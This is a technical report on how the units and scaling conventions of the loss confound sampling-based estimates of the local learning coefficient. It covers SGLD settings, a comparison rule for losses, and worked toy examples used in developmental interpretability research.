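# Confounds in comparing sampling-based estimates across different loss functions

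## What do these methods estimate, and how?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a trained neural network is, which roughly means how much its weights can change before its performance gets worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, and some AI safety researchers estimate it to follow how networks change during training. They estimate it by sampling, in which a program moves the trained weights at random, keeps them near their starting point, and records how the loss changes. Two newer measurements, Bayesian influence functions and susceptibilities, use the same random movement.

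### Losses and their landscapes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. For a network that predicts positions or velocities, it is usually the squared error, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth. Averaging the loss over all the examples gives L(w), one number for each setting w of all the weights. With only two weights, you could draw L as the height of a surface over a plane, which is why people call it a loss landscape. Training moves downhill on this surface and stops at some w*, ideally at the bottom of a basin.

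In neural networks, many nearby weight settings compute exactly the same function, so the basin is usually not shaped like a round bowl. For example, suppose a network's hidden units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Halving every weight going into a unit, along with its bias, and doubling every weight coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor, so a continuous curve of equivalent settings passes through w*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes another case, in which a layer ignores one of its inputs because the matching column of its weight matrix holds only zeros. The weights in the previous layer that produce that input can then take any values. The lowest points of the landscape therefore form curves and surfaces, which may cross one another. Statisticians call models with this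 kind of redundancy singular.

The standard way to describe a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The curvature is zero along a line of equivalent weight settings, so a formula that treats the basin as a bowl predicts an infinite volume of good weights.

### The learning coefficient as an exponent

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through volumes instead. Fix a small ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss than w*, and choose a tolerance δ. Let V(δ) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than δ. As δ goes to zero, this volume follows the law

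V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. The exponent λ is the LLC. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is a plain power of the tolerance.

Three losses, each with two weights, show how the exponent behaves. In all three, w* is the origin and the minimum loss is zero.

For L = w1² + w2², the points with loss below δ form a disc of radius √δ. Its area is πδ, so λ = 1.

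For L = w1², the second weight has no effect on the loss. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the points with loss below δ form a strip of width 2√δ and length 2. The area is 4√δ, so λ = 1/2.

For L = w1⁴ + w2⁴, both weights affect the loss, but its minimum is very flat. Substituting w = δ^(1/4)·u turns the condition L < δ into u1⁴ + u2⁴ < 1, a fixed shape with area about 3.71. Each weight contributes a factor of δ^(1/4), so the original area is about 3.71·√δ and λ is again 1/2.

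| Loss | Area at δ = 0.01 | Area at δ = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 1 |
| w1², with w2 unused | 0.400 | 0.0400 | 1/2 |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | 0.371 | 0.0371 | 1/2 |

The areas are this report's own calculations, not published results. When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area and the other two regions lose 90%. With a smaller λ, the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls.

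The second and third losses have the same λ for different reasons. The second has a weight that doesn't affect the loss, while both weights in the third affect it, but only very slightly near the origin. The Hessian shows curvature in one direction for the second loss and in none for the third, so counting curved directions would give the wrong λ for the third. The constants 4 and 3.71 don't affect λ.

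In a model with d weights, no redundancy, and positive curvature in every direction at the minimum, λ is d/2. One can read 2λ as an effective number of weights, though it need not be a whole number. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error. The logarithm in the general law appears when valleys cross. For L = a²b², whose minimum is the pair of axes, Levine finds an area of order √δ·log(1/δ), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

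### From volumes to an average loss

For a network with millions of weights, computing V(δ) directly is hopeless. The estimator gets at the exponent indirectly, by drawing weights from a probability distribution that favours low loss and looking at how high the loss is on average. That distribution is the localised posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|² )

Here n is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature. Their product nβ sets how strongly the distribution disfavours higher loss. The second term keeps the samples near the trained weights w*, and the localisation strength γ sets how tightly. When β = 1 and the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, the distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior centred on w*.

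Why should an average loss reveal a volume exponent? The following argument is an own calculation, and it ignores the spring. Suppose V(δ) = c·δ^λ exactly. The amount of weight space with excess loss close to δ is the derivative of V, which is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβδ). The excess loss of a random sample then has a density proportional to δ^(λ−1)·exp(−nβδ), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiply the mean by nβ and λ comes out. This is the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

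λ̂ = nβ · ( average sampled loss − L(w*) )

For the first toy loss, each weight has variance 1/(2nβ) under the density proportional to exp(−nβ(w1² + w2²)). The average loss is therefore 1/(nβ), and the estimate is 1, the correct value.

For a real network, the power law holds only in the limit of small δ, but the samples lie at a finite height above the minimum. The estimate λ̂ therefore depends on the sampling settings, while λ is a property of the loss landscape. Sumio Watanabe, who created singular learning theory, connected the two by proving that at the temperature set by β = 1/log n, the average of n times the loss exceeds its minimum by λ·log n, to leading order as n grows. At that temperature nβ is n/log n, which increases with the amount of data, so the samples move closer to the minimum.

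Watanabe's theorem concerns the whole space of weights. Lau and colleagues added the spring to study the one solution that training reached. They show that the localised average has an expansion of the right form, with some coefficient in place of λ. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, and their experiments support the conjecture.

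### One run of the sampler

Drawing from the localised posterior is a hard problem of its own in millions of dimensions. The usual tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced in 2011. It is ordinary training by small batches of data with random noise added to every step:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (ε/2)·[ nβ·∇L_B(w(t)) + γ·(w(t) − w*) ] + noise

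∇L_B is the gradient of the average loss on the current batch, and the noise is an independent normal draw for every weight, with mean zero and variance ε. The step size ε appears in both the drift and the noise, and the balance between them makes the method a sampler. In continuous time, a particle that drifts down the slope of a function U and receives noise of matching strength spends time near each point in proportion to exp(−U). Taking U to be nβL plus the spring term gives the localised posterior. Welling and Teh's result is that the weights converge to true posterior samples as the step size shrinks towards zero over the run, but LLC estimation normally keeps ε fixed.

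This example uses realistic numbers from an experiment by Lau and colleagues. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, and estimated the LLC at regular points in training. Their pseudocode sets β = 1/log n, so nβ is about 4,621 for 50,000 images. They used ε = 2×10⁻⁷, γ = 1, batches of 2,048 images and runs of 3,000 steps. A run with those settings goes as follows (the derived figures are this report's own calculations).

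1. Load the trained weights w* and compute their average loss on the whole dataset.
2. Draw a batch of 2,048 images. Record the average loss on it at the current weights and compute the gradient.
3. Move the weights. The factor (ε/2)·nβ is about 0.00046, so the loss term amounts to an ordinary training step with that learning rate. The spring moves each weight back by one ten-millionth of its distance from w*. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.00045 per weight.
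4. Go back to step 2, until there are 3,000 recorded losses. They rise at first, since the run began near a minimum and the noise drives the weights up the sides of the basin. If all is well they level off.
5. Throw away the first 2,700 losses. This is the burn-in, the stretch before the run has settled.
6. Average the last 300 losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by 4,621. If the sampled losses were on average 0.05 higher than the loss at w*, the estimate would be about 231.

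Step 2 uses the batch loss in place of the loss on the full dataset, because the program already computes the batch loss to get its gradient. Lau and colleagues compared this version with a more exact but much slower sampler on a small ReLU network, and the two gave similar estimates at every dataset size tested, from 100 to 100,000 examples.

None of this shows that the estimate is right for ResNet18, whose true λ nobody knows. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, a 2026 paper on calculating the coefficient by algebra, notes that SGLD-based estimates come with no guarantee that the sampler has converged, and that calibration can require substantial resources when the true value is unknown.

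The best available test uses deep linear networks, which consist of matrix multiplications without any nonlinearity and for which Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and found that the estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range. The agreement is impressive, but the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the global minima, while the experiment measured the coefficient at one of them. They say they expect little difference but do not know. They also retuned the sampler by network size, using a step size of 5×10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for the smallest networks and 2×10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for the largest.

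### Covariances from the same samples

The LLC estimate uses only the average of the sampled losses, but one can also evaluate other quantities at each sampled w and measure how they vary together. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Its Bayesian influence function (BIF) is minus the covariance, over the sampled weights, between the loss on one training example and some other quantity, typically the loss on a second example. The BIF approximates the effect on that quantity of giving the training example slightly more weight. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies parts of a network, such as a single attention head in a language model. It defines a susceptibility as the response of the part's sampled loss to a small change in the data distribution,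 for example a shift towards computer code. This also reduces to a covariance over samples from the localised posterior. Both methods use SGLD, with all of its settings.

### What the estimates are for

Developmental interpretability is the research programme that uses these tools most. The description of its main software library, *DevInterp* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), gives its aim as detecting, locating and eventually controlling the development of structure over training. The safety argument is that two networks can have the same loss and behave the same way on every test while working differently inside, so they may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A new capability can also form while the loss curve looks smooth. If the LLC changes when internal structure changes, a curve of LLC estimates over training would give some warning, even if nobody knew in advance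 what to look for.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) is the best-known attempt. It tracks the LLC through the training of small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and treats plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages of development. According to the paper, only large changes should show up this way, such as the emergence of in-context learning (the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text). Levine judged in September 2026 that the programme had so far worked on relatively small networks with preliminary validation, although related estimators have already picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

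For this purpose an estimate need not equal λ. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 introduction to the method, puts less weight on an unbiased estimate than on correct ordering, meaning that the network with the larger true coefficient also has the larger estimate. This requirement is weaker, but it fails if the settings shift two estimates in different directions.

### The settings, and the problem they create

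A user has to choose many settings before sampling. The table lists the main ones, with the values Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used to sample two networks in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. One network predicts which sites of a lattice are occupied and has a cross-entropy loss. The other predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles and has a squared-error loss.

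| Setting | What it controls | Lattice network (cross-entropy) | Particle network (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, nβ | How strongly extra loss counts against a sample | 50 | 1,385 |
| Localisation strength, γ | Stiffness of the spring towards w* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size, ε | Length of each move and variance of the noise | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chain length, T | Steps in one run | 10,240 | 2,000 |
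| Burn-in | Steps discarded at the start | 9,728 | 1,800 |
| Batch size | Examples behind each gradient | 256 | 128 |
| Number of chains | Independent runs to average | 12 | 16 |

The user also makes choices that are not numerical, such as letting only some of the weights move or computing the loss on a chosen dataset, either of which gives a refined LLC. Many implementations also add a preconditioner, which gives each weight its own step size. In one of Lau and colleagues' tests, the estimate stayed the same, as it should, when they rescaled two layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to set the preconditioner by hand to match the rescaling.

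Kreer and colleagues treat nβ as a single number to tune, and they say that a rigorous understanding of how to choose β and γ is lacking, even though both are part of the definition of what they measure. The DevInterp library comes with a warning that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science". In practice, people choose settings by looking at the recorded losses. Hitchcock and colleagues rejected settings whose losses spiked, failed to level off or stayed strongly correlated from step to step, and settings under which separate chains levelled off at different values. They tuned their two networks separately and did not systematically study how far the results depend on the settings they chose. Their conclusions concern signs and trends within each network, so they don't need to compare susceptibilities between the two. Such a comparison would be between estimates made at values of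 nβ that differ by a factor of 28, on losses with different units.

Using the same sampler settings for every estimate is sensible when the loss stays the same, but it is much less clear what this achieves when the loss changes. Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of ResNet18 experiments so that the estimates would be comparable, and they used the same cross-entropy loss on the same images throughout. The sampler depends on nβ only through its product with the loss, and the size of a loss is partly a matter of convention. Kreer and colleagues define the loss of a text as a sum over its tokens, whereas Baker and colleagues treat each token as an example and average. For a text of 1,024 tokens, with 1,023 predictions to score, the two conventions differ by a factor of 1,023. Squared error also depends on physical units. If the particles' positions and velocities are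 recorded using centimetres instead of metres, every squared error becomes 10,000 times larger, although the network's predictions describe the same motion. If nβ is unchanged, the samples then have to stay 10,000 times closer to the minimum loss, measured in the old units, and each step down the gradient is 10,000 times as strong relative to the spring and the noise. A difference between estimates made with identical settings could therefore come from the networks, from the units, or from both.

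## When should two loss functions give the same learning coefficient?

λ doesn't depend on the sampler's settings, so it gives a baseline for comparing losses. If two losses have different λ at the same weights, a perfect sampler should give different estimates for them. If λ is the same for both, any difference between the estimates comes from the measurement. The toy examples and numbers in this section are this report's own calculations, not published results.

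### Multiplying a loss by a constant

In the volume law V(δ) ≈ C·δ^λ·(−log δ)^(m−1), δ is the tolerance on the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w*).

Now multiply the loss by a positive number c. The new excess loss is cK(w), which is below δ exactly when K(w) is below δ/c. The new volume is therefore

V(δ/c) ≈ C · c^(−λ) · δ^λ · (log c − log δ)^(m−1)

As δ goes to zero, log c becomes negligible compared with −log δ. The factor c^(−λ) doesn't depend on δ, so it only changes the constant in front. Both λ and m stay the same.

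Switching from metres to centimetres therefore doesn't change λ, and neither does summing the loss over a text's tokens instead of averaging it. If the loss w1² + w2² becomes 10,000 times larger, the area of weights with loss below the tolerance δ falls from πδ to πδ/10,000, but it still shrinks in proportion to δ.

### The comparison rule

Most pairs of losses aren't exact multiples of each other, but a weaker relation is enough. Suppose that in some ball around w* the excess losses K₁ and K₂ satisfy

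a·K₁(w) ≤ K₂(w) ≤ b·K₁(w)

for two fixed positive numbers a and b. Then both losses have the same λ at w*.

The proof compares volumes. If K₁(w) < δ/b, the right-hand inequality gives K₂(w) < δ. If K₂(w) < δ, the left-hand inequality gives K₁(w) < δ/a. Therefore

V₁(δ/b) ≤ V₂(δ) ≤ V₁(δ/a)

By the scaling argument, both outer volumes are constant multiples of δ^λ·(−log δ)^(m−1) for small δ, where λ and m are those of the first loss. V₂ follows a law of the same form, so it must have the same exponent to stay within these bounds as δ shrinks.

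Lin (2010) publishes a version of this rule in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* and credits it to Watanabe. Lau and colleagues use the same two-sided bound to show that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates in weight space. If only a·K₁ ≤ K₂ holds, it still follows that λ₁ ≤ λ₂.

Two losses can have the same minimisers but different learning coefficients. With a single weight w, the losses w² and w⁴ are both zero only at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The ratio w⁴/w² goes to zero there, so no positive a satisfies aw² ≤ w⁴ near the origin.

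Losses that people treat as interchangeable can have different learning coefficients. Root mean squared error ranks all networks in the same order as mean squared error. But if the network fits the data perfectly, the root is below δ when the mean squared error is below δ², so the volume is V(δ²) and λ doubles. If the best mean squared error is instead some M > 0, the excess of the root is close to K/(2√M) near w*, so the rule applies and λ is the same.

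### Which common losses agree?

| Pair of losses | Condition at w* | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss and c times that loss | None | Same |
| Squared error and Gaussian negative log-likelihood | Fixed noise level | Same |
| Cross-entropy and Brier score | Predictions match the true probabilities, which stay away from zero | Same |
| Cross-entropy and KL divergence to the trained model's predictions | Predictions match the true probabilities | Same |
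| Mean squared error and its square root | Smallest error above zero | Same |
| Mean squared error and its square root | Smallest error equal to zero | Doubles for the root |

**Squared error and Gaussian likelihood.** Suppose a model treats each observation y as its prediction f plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood is |y − f|²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the two excess losses differ by the factor 1/(2σ²). *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) derives the matching formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The factor has to be constant for the two losses to give the same learning coefficient λ. If training also adjusts σ, then σ is an extra weight, and λ rises by 1/2 as long as the best squared error is above zero.

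**Cross-entropy and Brier score.** The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the outcome vector, which has a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 elsewhere. If the true probabilities are q and the model predicts p, the expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by the sum of (p_i − q_i)², and the expected cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from q to p. Lin shows that when every q_i is nonzero and p is close to q, the KL divergence lies between two positive multiples of that sum of squares, so the two losses have equal λ by the comparison rule.

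The multiples can be very large. With two outcomes, one of which has probability q, the KL divergence is about 1/(4q(1 − q)) times the Brier excess when p is close to q. This ratio is 1 at q = 0.5, about 25 at q = 0.01 and about 25,000 at q = 0.00001. Language models give most tokens tiny probabilities, so the two losses can have the same λ but penalise the same small error very differently.

The rule fails at q = 0. If a model assigns probability w² to an impossible outcome, its excess cross-entropy is about w² and its excess Brier score is 2w⁴, so the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

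*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies how the language model Pythia-1B learns to match brackets. It replaces the cross-entropy on observed tokens with the KL divergence from the saved network's predictions to those of the perturbed network. The saved network is then an exact minimum, because KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two networks make the same predictions.

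If the saved network predicts the true probabilities, its excess cross-entropy is identical to the KL divergence from its own predictions. Otherwise the two losses can have different λ, even when w* minimises both. Suppose an event has probability 0.75, and a one-weight model predicts it with log-odds −w². The model can't predict a probability above 0.5, so its best weight is w = 0. Near there the excess cross-entropy is about w²/4, because moving away from w = 0 lowers a prediction that is already too low. The KL divergence from the model's own prediction at w = 0 is only about w⁴/8, so the coefficients are again 1/2 for cross-entropy and 1/4 for KL. In general, KL to the model's own predictions measures how freely the weights can move without changing the predictions, while cross-entropy measures how freely they can move without worsening the fit to the data.

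Of these pairs, only losses that are exact multiples of each other have the same λ unconditionally. The condition on the true probabilities is strong, and no language model meets it exactly, so equal λ under cross-entropy and Brier score is an idealisation for real networks.

### Where λ can really differ

When the model can't match the true distribution, two losses may have their minima at different weights. Suppose an event has probability 0.01 in one situation and 0.5 in another, equally common one, and a model predicts w in the first and 0.3 + w in the second. No w makes both predictions correct. The Brier score is lowest at w = 0.105, halfway between the values that fit each situation, 0.01 and 0.2. Cross-entropy is lowest at about w = 0.035, because it penalises errors near probability zero more heavily. Cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient at the Brier minimum, so it has no λ there.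 One can measure λ for each loss at its own minimum, but that compares two different networks.

**The loss covers only some tokens or tasks.** Let L be a weighted average of losses on several tasks, and suppose w* minimises each of them. Changing the weights does not change λ as long as they all stay positive, because the new excess loss lies between two positive multiples of the old one. The same holds for averaging within each text first and then across texts of different lengths.

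Dropping a task altogether, however, can lower λ, though by the one-sided rule it can't raise it. For example, if one task has loss w1² and another has w2², any mixture of them has λ = 1, but either task alone has λ = 1/2. The change is abrupt, since even a mixture with 0.01% of the second task has λ = 1, but such a small share would hardly affect a sampler working at a finite height above the minimum.

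This relies on w* being a minimum for each task separately. The losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², for example, have minima at 1 and −1, but their average has its minimum at 0. Ji and colleagues score only the positions that matter for their bracket task, and a dataset-refined LLC restricts the loss in a similar way. Either restricted loss can have a different λ from the full training loss.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of likelihood. Regret is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the current policy (the rule by which the agent acts). In the paper's gridworld, a simulated mouse moves towards cheese, often with several equally short routes to it.

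Regret doesn't depend on which of the equally good routes the mouse takes, but a likelihood does if the data come from an expert with particular habits. Suppose up and left are equally good in some position. The mouse makes a bad move with probability v², and s is the share of its good moves that go up. Regret is proportional to v², so λ = 1/2. Cross-entropy against an expert who divides moves equally between up and left exceeds its minimum by about v² + 2(s − 1/2)², so λ = 1.

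Elliott and colleagues also vary how strongly the agent discounts later rewards and how often the cheese starts in a corner. They note that the optimal policies are the same for all settings strictly between 0 and 1, so it makes sense to measure a trained network with a different setting. Having the same minimisers doesn't guarantee the same λ, as w² and w⁴ show, but the comparison rule applies here because there are finitely many possible journeys, and changing either setting multiplies each journey's contribution to the regret by a positive, bounded factor. So λ doesn't depend on the settings at an optimal policy. The argument doesn't carry over to the suboptimal policies at which training pauses, because a small change in the weights there can make some journeys contribute less regret and others more.

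### Cross-entropy on perfectly separable data

Some losses have no minimum at any finite weights. One example is the cross-entropy of a classifier whose log-odds for the label +1 are wx, trained on x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. Its mean cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls from about 0.0067 at w = 5 to 0.000045 at w = 10. Wherever training stops, a slightly larger w has a lower loss, so the trained weights are not a local minimum and λ is undefined there.

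The problem extends beyond toy classifiers. Suppose a network's last layer is linear and the network gives the correct class the highest score on every training example. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 1.01 widens every gap between the correct score and the others, which lowers the cross-entropy on every example. Such a network is therefore never at a local minimum of the plain training cross-entropy. Lau and colleagues report that the training loss collapsed to zero in most of their ResNet18 runs, so this is common in practice.

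Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, rule out the problem by assuming bounded log-odds and labels noisy enough that each class always has at least some fixed probability. Excess cross-entropy is then equivalent to the mean squared error in the log-odds near the best predictor, so the comparison rule applies.

Other ways to get a finite minimum also change the loss. Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with values such as 0.05 and 0.95, which makes the best log-odds finite. Using KL to the trained model's own predictions makes w* a minimum by construction. Restricting the weights to a box puts the minimum at the edge, where the loss has a nonzero slope. In the one-weight example, this gives λ = 1 because of the box rather than the classifier, whereas an ordinary minimum inside the box gives λ = 1/2.

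### What the theory assumes about the loss

The volume definition requires a local minimum and an analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. It doesn't require a likelihood, and Wang and Yang define λ for general losses. Elliott and colleagues list sigmoid, GELU and swish units as analytic. ReLU units have a kink at zero, so the standard theorems don't cover them directly.

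The link from λ to Bayesian learning, which justifies the usual estimator, needs more assumptions. In the standard setting, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the weights lie in a bounded region, and the number of examples n grows while the network stays the same size. A technical condition called relatively finite variance also requires that all the best weights make the same predictions, and that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others is at most a constant times its mean. According to *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025), this condition holds whenever the model can match the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

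Everyday training departs from these assumptions in several ways:

- **Dependent tokens.** Neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, treat each whole context as one example and sum the loss over its tokens, which gives a proper likelihood if the contexts are independent. The average over tokens is that likelihood loss divided by a constant. It has the same λ, but n now has to count contexts.
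- **Weight decay.** A penalty on large weights can remove the valley of equivalent solutions. The loss (ab − 1)² has a curve of minima and λ = 1/2. Adding κ(a² + b²), for any κ between 0 and 1, leaves only isolated minima with λ = 1.
- **Reweighted or masked losses.** These may not be likelihoods for the data at all. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* includes an experiment that measures a likelihood and a training loss on the same networks.
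- **Rewards.** Elliott and colleagues had to prove new versions of the main theorems, for examples that are independent but come from different policies. For optimal policies they assume that no possible journey earns more than the best average reward from its starting point, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy.

Assuming large n is a problem even with a perfect likelihood. Wang and Yang note that the standard results don't apply directly to networks with far more weights than examples, and they prove bounds for finite n instead. Levine adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train these networks. These limitations don't change the volume exponent at a genuine minimum, but they weaken the argument that an average of sampled losses will estimate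 it correctly.

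## How do loss scale and temperature change an estimate?

Multiplying a loss by a constant c leaves λ unchanged but changes the finite estimate exactly as multiplying nβ by c would. A reported nβ therefore specifies the temperature only if the units of the loss are also reported. The calculations and toy examples in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

### Why loss scale and temperature are one setting

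Suppose two people run plain SGLD from the same weights w*, with the same batches and the same random noise. One uses the loss cL and the inverse temperature nβ. The other uses the loss L and the inverse temperature c·nβ. The gradient term in the first person's update is

nβ·∇(cL_B) = (c·nβ)·∇L_B

which is also the gradient term in the second person's update. The spring and the noise don't involve the loss, so both chains take the same first step. They then start the second step from the same place, and so on to the end of the run. The estimates agree as well:

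nβ·( average of cL − cL(w*) ) = (c·nβ)·( average of L − L(w*) )

This holds for any step size and chain length, including runs that are too short or unstable. The proof requires the same nβ in the sampler and the final formula, and a step size that doesn't depend on the gradients. Some preconditioners adjust the step size based on the size of recent gradients, so with them a larger loss also changes the steps.

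Adding a constant to the loss has no effect, since it has no gradient and cancels in the subtraction. Only multiplicative factors matter.

### Directions below the curvature cut-off

How much c matters depends on the shape of the basin. The simplest case is a quadratic loss with curvature h_i in direction i:

L(w) = L(w*) + ½ Σ h_i·u_i²

where u_i is the distance from w* in that direction. The localised posterior is then proportional to exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ)·u_i²), so each u_i is an independent normal variable with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). The average excess loss from direction i is ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

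λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

Every curved direction should contribute ½ to the estimate, because λ is half the number of curved directions, but each contributes less. A direction whose curvature equals γ/nβ, the curvature cut-off, contributes ¼. One with ten times that curvature contributes 0.45, and one with a tenth of it contributes 0.05. Without the factor of ½, the sum of these contributions is the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, where the penalty on large coefficients corresponds to the spring.

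Suppose a model has two directions with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and that nβ = 30 and γ = 100, so the cut-off γ/(nβ) is about 3.3. The first direction contributes ½·300/400 = 0.375 and the second contributes ½·3/103 = 0.015, which gives an estimate of about 0.39. The true λ is 1. Multiplying the loss by 10 lowers the cut-off to 0.33 and raises the contributions to 0.484 and 0.115. The estimate rises to 0.60, although the network, its predictions and λ are unchanged.

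The estimate approaches 1 slowly, reaching 0.87 when the original loss is multiplied by 100 and 0.98 when it is multiplied by 1,000. Directions with curvature near the cut-off make the estimate sensitive to c. If every direction were either completely flat or curved far more sharply than the cut-off, changing c would make little difference.

A change of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose network A has one direction with curvature 100, and network B has five directions with curvature 0.1. Their true coefficients are 0.5 and 2.5. At nβ = 30 and γ = 100, the estimates are in the wrong order, with 0.48 for A and 0.07 for B. The order becomes correct once the loss is about 8 times larger. So c matters even to a user who only wants to know which of two networks has the larger λ.

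Estimates can be even less accurate for singular directions. For the one-weight loss w⁴, λ is ¼. With nβ = 30 and γ = 100 again, the spring holds w so close to zero that the loss is negligible, and the estimate is about 0.008. At this γ, nβ would have to be about 100,000 to bring the estimate within 10% of the true value. With γ = 1, nβ = 30 gives 0.235. This is because the estimate for this loss depends on nβ/γ², whereas in a quadratic basin it depends on nβ/γ. A strong spring therefore hides very flat directions, which are the reason for using λ instead of a count of curved directions.

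Lau and colleagues similarly warn in their troubleshooting advice that too large a γ can overwhelm the gradient signal and destroy the sampler's sensitivity to the local geometry. For problem cases, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10. In the quadratic formula, though, whether γ is large or small depends on how it compares with nβh, and h is proportional to the loss scale.

### Scale factors hidden in a loss

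Papers often call a loss "squared error" or "cross-entropy" without giving the constant in front. The table shows some common ways that constant can change. The last column applies each change to the example with curvatures 10 and 0.1, where the estimate starts at 0.39.

| Change to the loss | c | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From nats (natural logarithms) to bits | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| From squared error to Gaussian likelihood with σ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
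| From squared error to Gaussian likelihood with σ = 0.1 | 50 | 0.80 |
| From the mean over 53 outputs to their sum | 53 | 0.80 |
| From the mean over 1,023 predicted tokens to their sum | 1,023 | 0.98 |
| From the mean over 100 scored positions to the mean over all 1,024 | 0.098 | 0.11 |

The Gaussian factor of 1/(2σ²) is easy to miss. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) includes it in the loss, then describes the loss as just the mean squared error. That is true for finding λ, but at a finite temperature, changing σ from 1 to 0.1 is the same as multiplying nβ by 100. If a network learns σ during training and the loss includes σ, the scale also changes between checkpoints.

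Sometimes the data don't determine σ. In their tests on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues generated the outputs without noise, which they describe as effectively setting a very small σ². Without noise, no particular σ is correct, so the statistical model doesn't fix the scale of the loss.

The masked positions in the last row affect c through the way a program averages the loss. A program may set the loss to zero at positions that don't count, such as padding at the end of a short text, but still divide the total by the full length, including those positions. This multiplies the average loss by the fraction of positions that count, so c varies between datasets when that fraction does. If the full length is the same, a dataset with 500 scored positions per text would have five times the loss scale of one with 100, even if the average loss per scored position were equal.

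Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) give a realistic example in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Their networks learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The training loss, as written in the paper, is half the squared error summed over all examples and outputs, whereas machine-learning software usually averages over both by default. For their baseline of p = 53, with 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs in the training set, the two losses differ by a factor of about 30,000. Their sampler's setting of nβ = 30 would therefore have quite different effects under the two losses.

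Summing the loss would also confound any comparison between different values of p. Doubling p quadruples the number of pairs, so the summed loss is four times as large at the same error per example. Keeping nβ at 30 would then effectively make the sampler four times colder.

### Which values of nβ do people use?

The original choice of nβ is Watanabe's n/log n, which Lau and colleagues use for most of their experiments. This gives 72,382 for a million examples and 4,621 for the 50,000 images in the ResNet18 run.

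Another convention replaces the dataset size n with the batch size m. The minimal example in the documentation for van Wingerden and colleagues' library passes the data loader, which supplies the batches, to the function default_nbeta. The function returns m/log m, which is 26 for batches of 128 and 148 for batches of 1,024. In the two-direction example, that change in batch size alone would raise the estimate from 0.38 to 0.53. People usually choose a batch size that fits their hardware's memory, and Watanabe's theorem does not make the temperature depend on it.

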